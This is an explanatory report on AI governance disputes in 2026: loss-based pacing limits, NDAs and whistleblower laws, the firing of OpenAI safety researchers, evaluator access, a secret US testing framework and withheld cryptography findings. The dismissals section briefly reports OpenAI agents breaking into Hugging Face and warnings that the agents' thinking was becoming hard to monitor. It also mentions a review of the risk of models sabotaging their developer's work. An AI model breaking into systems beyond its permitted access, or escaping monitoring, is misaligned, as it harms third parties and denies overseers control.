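Mowshowitz had suspected that securities law would keep Anthropic from answering before December 14, when the quiet period after its share sale ended. Anthropic answered on December 4. Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve also revealed three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026.

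Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also used OpenAI's data to criticise its proposal. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the scores he compared, using Anthropic's version of a capability index from Epoch AI:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
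|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. The nearly identical losses of the first three models also suggest that OpenAI built them on the same or very similar pretrained models and spent its effort on the later stages of training.

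METR has since tried to explain why OpenAI's loss departs from its earlier trend when two broader capability indices do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more output tokens. METR published the hypothesis in a research note, which received less review than its usual reports.

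## Confidentiality duties of AI company staff and outside evaluators

Employees of AI companies know their employers' secret training figures and are often the first to notice problems with unreleased models. Their contracts usually forbid them to discuss either in public. Few people object to NDAs that protect trade secrets. The disputes at OpenAI since 2024 have been about agreements that went further, and about how much staff may tell outside evaluators whom the company invited.

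### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an unusually strict agreement. According to the passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, it barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many employees this equity was probably worth millions of dollars.

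Companies often offer departing staff extra money in return for a promise not to criticise them, and an employee who refuses is no worse off. OpenAI instead threatened to take back past pay from those who refused. It also banned staff from mentioning the agreement, which misled outsiders because they could not tell whether a former employee was silent out of contentment or because of a contract.

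Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company. He later told the New York Times that the equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. In a 2024 interview with Fortune, he described a "chilling effect" on staff still at the company who wanted to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and said the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what they could publish.

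Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied within a day or so of Piper's story. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his statement that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it but wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. Some had Altman's signature, though he may have signed them without reading them closely. Vox also found two cases in which OpenAI gave people only seven days to accept the exit terms.

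On May 23 the company wrote to former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of them from the ban on criticism. The exceptions were agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Outsiders could not easily check how many people remained bound, because anyone still under the original terms could not say so.

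Like OpenAI, Anthropic had included such clauses in some severance agreements, as the company's Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024, though it had not tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing them and that anyone who had signed one was free to disclose it and to raise safety concerns.

### The right to warn and the securities complaint

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six of the thirteen withheld their names. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

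- The company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
- It will set up an anonymous way to report such concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert body.
- It will let staff discuss the concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

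The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept because it lets employees judge when the other channels have failed. The signatories limited it by agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. They wanted these promises because ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive SEC rewards for useful tips. An SEC rule forbids anyone from impeding reports to it of possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce an NDA, and the SEC has applied the rule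 to privately held companies. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The SEC does not normally confirm whether it is investigating a complaint. Even a successful complaint would help only people who report securities violations, such as misleading investors, and not those whose concern is that a model is dangerous.

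### Whistleblower laws

Legislators have since moved towards protecting warnings about danger as well as reports of lawbreaking. California's SB 53 already protects both. The European Union extended its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act in August 2026, and Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a US federal bill in May 2025.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
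|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act's transparency rules | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority to act |
| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, the authorities and, in some cases, the public |
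| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US Senate bill) | Employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to substantial dangers from AI | The employer, federal agencies or Congress |

SB 53 bars developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop a covered employee from making a protected report. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But a protected report must concern either a breach of the act or a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who believes the company is rushing its safety tests would have to connect this to one of those two grounds.

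SB 53 also leaves out many people who might have something to report. An engineer whose job does not involve safety incidents gets only California's general protection for reporting suspected illegality. Contractors and outside evaluators are not covered employees. The law does not protect anyone for going to a journalist, and it applies only to companies that have trained a model above its compute threshold.

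The EU directive is broader in this respect. It protects a person who goes public if the authorities have failed to act in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public. It also shields people from liability for breaking an NDA if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of the law. It still covers only disclosures about such breaches, so a danger that the AI Act does not address falls outside it.

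### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact at the company.

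The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces Korbak's account. He wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. Nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, and he received nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

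Balesni gave a similar account. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied this. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote in a joint letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

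Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, but did not publicly describe any violation. A company may have good legal reasons not to publish accusations against former staff, but OpenAI could still have given each of them the details privately, and Balesni publicly invited it to do so.

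The two sides agree on more than their statements make it seem. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, mentioned policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. The word "accessing" fits Wang's account of the inbox, so her dismissal, at least, may have had little to do with METR. Korbak and OpenAI both describe a dispute over information he gave an evaluator. They disagree about whether he broke a rule, and nobody outside can settle that without seeing the rule and the messages. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI told its staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

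SB 53 would probably not protect Korbak's conversations with METR, because it does not list outside evaluators as recipients. It might protect his warnings to his managers if they concerned a catastrophic risk. He would then have to show that those warnings contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him anyway.

OpenAI has fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before. It dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a document about safety preparations that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. If his account is accurate, OpenAI had more than two years after the firings to write a clearer rule on sharing such documents with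 outside researchers.

### Terms for outside evaluators

An evaluator who wants to examine an unreleased model or a company's internal records needs the company's permission, and the company normally decides what to show, for how long, and under what NDA. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI let researchers from the safety groups METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the incident. The researchers published their report in late August 2026 and called their investigation brief. The report still revealed how large the attack was, which was almost certainly unwelcome publicity for OpenAI. Its publication counts in favour of the arrangement, though readers have to trust that the company supplied all the relevant records.

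A term requiring company approval before publication is more sensitive than one governing access. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. METR added that no other report on its website had required such approval. An approval clause can protect a trade secret, but it also lets a company delay or soften an unwelcome finding, and readers cannot see earlier drafts. By disclosing the clause, METR at least let readers take that possibility into account.

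Anthropic used a better arrangement when METR reviewed its 2025 report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work. Anthropic wrote the report and chose the redactions, but METR received the unredacted text and could judge whether the missing passages affected the conclusions. Readers still could not check the redactions themselves, but they had METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's.

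The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and companies give it access voluntarily. In 2024 it said it would keep the details of its test methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the results. It also said it would publish only some of its findings and leave out proprietary and security-sensitive information. Its first published results, in May 2024, identified five models only by colour names such as Red and Purple, so readers could not tell which companies' models had the reported weaknesses. Later that year the institute and its American counterpart published joint reports on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

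METR's August 2026 report is more useful for holding a company to account because it examined a named company's conduct in a specific incident. The institute can draw on secret intelligence about threats, which a nonprofit would not see. The public can also request the institute's records under Britain's freedom-of-information law, subject to exemptions for commercial interests, confidences and national security, whereas METR has no duty to answer such requests. Both depend on companies for access to the next model, which gives them a reason to avoid quarrels even where the contract allows criticism. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissal of its main contact at OpenAI, possibly because of an NDA, caution or a lack of facts.

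Altman promised on September 12, 2026 that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. The dismissals came less than a month later. More access will achieve little if staff are afraid to answer evaluators' questions, so a written rule on what employees may share matters as much as the evaluators' contracts.

### The undisclosed US testing framework

The US government has also tested unreleased models under agreements with their developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda giving the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency and did not cover every leading company.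 The institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, nevertheless published some results.

That openness depended on officials' goodwill. The White House told the centre in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments, and no contract or statute prevented this. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that the centre had already taken down, on officials' instructions, an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The centre continued to test models internally.

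President Trump's executive order of the same month gave security agencies the leading role. According to the Federal Register text, the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to count as "covered frontier models". Developers who join the voluntary early-access scheme can help the government select the "trusted partners" who get a model before its general release. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even disclose who took part. Companies may evidently disclose their own participation, since Altman confirmed that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model.

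Officials finished the detailed framework by August 1 and briefed only a handful of firms on it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported an industry objection that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer for a review they know so little about. By September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

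Protect Democracy sued in September to enforce a public records request it had filed on August 7. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes the group's concern that the government is in effect choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get them, without any law authorizing it to do so. The executive order's disclaimer about licensing contradicts this, but outsiders would need to read the framework to know how voluntary it is in practice.

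The government first released 132 pages, within two weeks of the lawsuit, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they disclosed very little of the framework. In September the two sides agreed to narrow the request. On October 30 the government announced that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would withhold them all. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that this came despite the agreement.

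In such lawsuits, the government normally has to list what it is withholding and why. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list:

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
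| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, June to September | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, confidential business information |

Officials were telling companies which partners could have early access more than a month before they finished the seven-page framework. The government defends withholding the names of the partners it cleared partly on the grounds that it derived them from the companies' confidential customer lists.

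The national security claim is harder to understand because that exemption covers only properly classified information, and the White House had described the framework as unclassified in August. Part of the document may always have been classified, or officials may have classified it later, which the rules allow after a records request only if a senior official is involved. A judge could review the pages in private to decide whether the claim holds, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on it as of early November.

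In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the tests can stay classified and proposes a compromise modelled on export controls. For decades the government has published the technical thresholds at which a product needs a licence, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could similarly publish the level of cyber capability that triggers a review. A threshold for what a model can do is harder to define than one for a chip's speed, so the published version might be imprecise, but developers would have a rough idea of whether to expect a review.

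### The withheld cryptography findings

In 2026 Anthropic released its more sensitive cryptographic findings more cautiously. In July it published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had helped find, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and one on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. In November the company was more careful with results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. It first shared them privately with several cryptographers (Knodel 2026, *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*). A review group published its assessment alongside the findings and concluded that they did not break the standards in practice. But rumours had already spread during the private stage, including in a speculative article in Nature.

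Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld a third set of findings. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They recommend a faster move to the new quantum-resistant standards, which mostly replace older methods such as RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, so the weaknesses are probably in one of these older methods, though the companies have not said which.

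The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the agency wanted such work limited to small, defined teams that coordinated closely with it. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a "new" and "valid" discovery but saw no immediate danger. The companies' statement did not mention a pause, and AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took it as a sign that their tests were continuing.

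The case for withholding the methods is strong. A software company can usually fix a flaw within weeks and then publish the details, but fixing a weakness in the underlying mathematics means replacing the encryption in a vast number of systems. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, expect to need until the first half of 2027 to convert their own systems. Publishing the methods now would help attackers long before most defenders had replaced their encryption.

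Secrecy also harms those defenders. A bank or hospital that does not know which method is weak cannot tell which systems to convert first, and independent cryptographers cannot check how serious the problem is. Without the discovery dates, nobody outside the government can work out how long it knew before it warned the public. The delay matters because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it might gain from a weakness that stays secret. There is no evidence that it tried to exploit this one, and it publicly urged a faster switch.

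*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when defenders need time, but opposes slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, argues that mathematical discoveries will not stay within one country or a few companies, so a pause would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. She also says that people trust today's cryptography largely because independent experts have spent decades trying to break it. Her position leaves a difficulty, because independent experts cannot scrutinise results that only two companies and the government have seen. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

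### Precedents from the 1970s

Governments and researchers had a similar dispute when academics began to publish serious work on cryptography. In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' professional body, to warn that publishing such research might break arms export rules. He wrote as a private citizen, but the letter alarmed universities. For several months, MIT held back copies of the paper that introduced RSA. On a lawyer's advice, the Stanford professor Martin Hellman presented his students' work himself at a conference that October to spare them the legal risk.

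The government also used secrecy orders, which forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received one for an encryption device, and officials withdrew it after a public outcry. That same year, Justice Department lawyers concluded that requiring a licence to publish cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional.

In 1981 a study group that included academics and the NSA's top lawyer recommended a voluntary system instead. Researchers would send the agency their papers before publication and could ignore any changes it requested. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would restrain research. Anthropic and OpenAI's consultations with the government are also officially voluntary, but unlike the terms of the 1981 system, theirs have not been published.

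Historical evidence is mixed on whether this kind of secrecy lasts. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a method equivalent to RSA in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but the MIT researchers found it independently only four years after Cocks. This supports Goldwasser's view that discoveries cannot be contained for long.

A case at IBM suggests the opposite, and it is closer to the present one because it concerned a method of attack. By 1974, while working on a US encryption standard, the company's designers had discovered a powerful technique for breaking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. After discussions with the NSA, they strengthened the standard against it and kept the technique secret. Academics did not publish it until 1990. IBM's secret lasted 16 years when few people outside government worked on cryptography. Many more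 do now, and several companies have AI models that can search for the same weaknesses, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's secrets will probably last a much shorter time.
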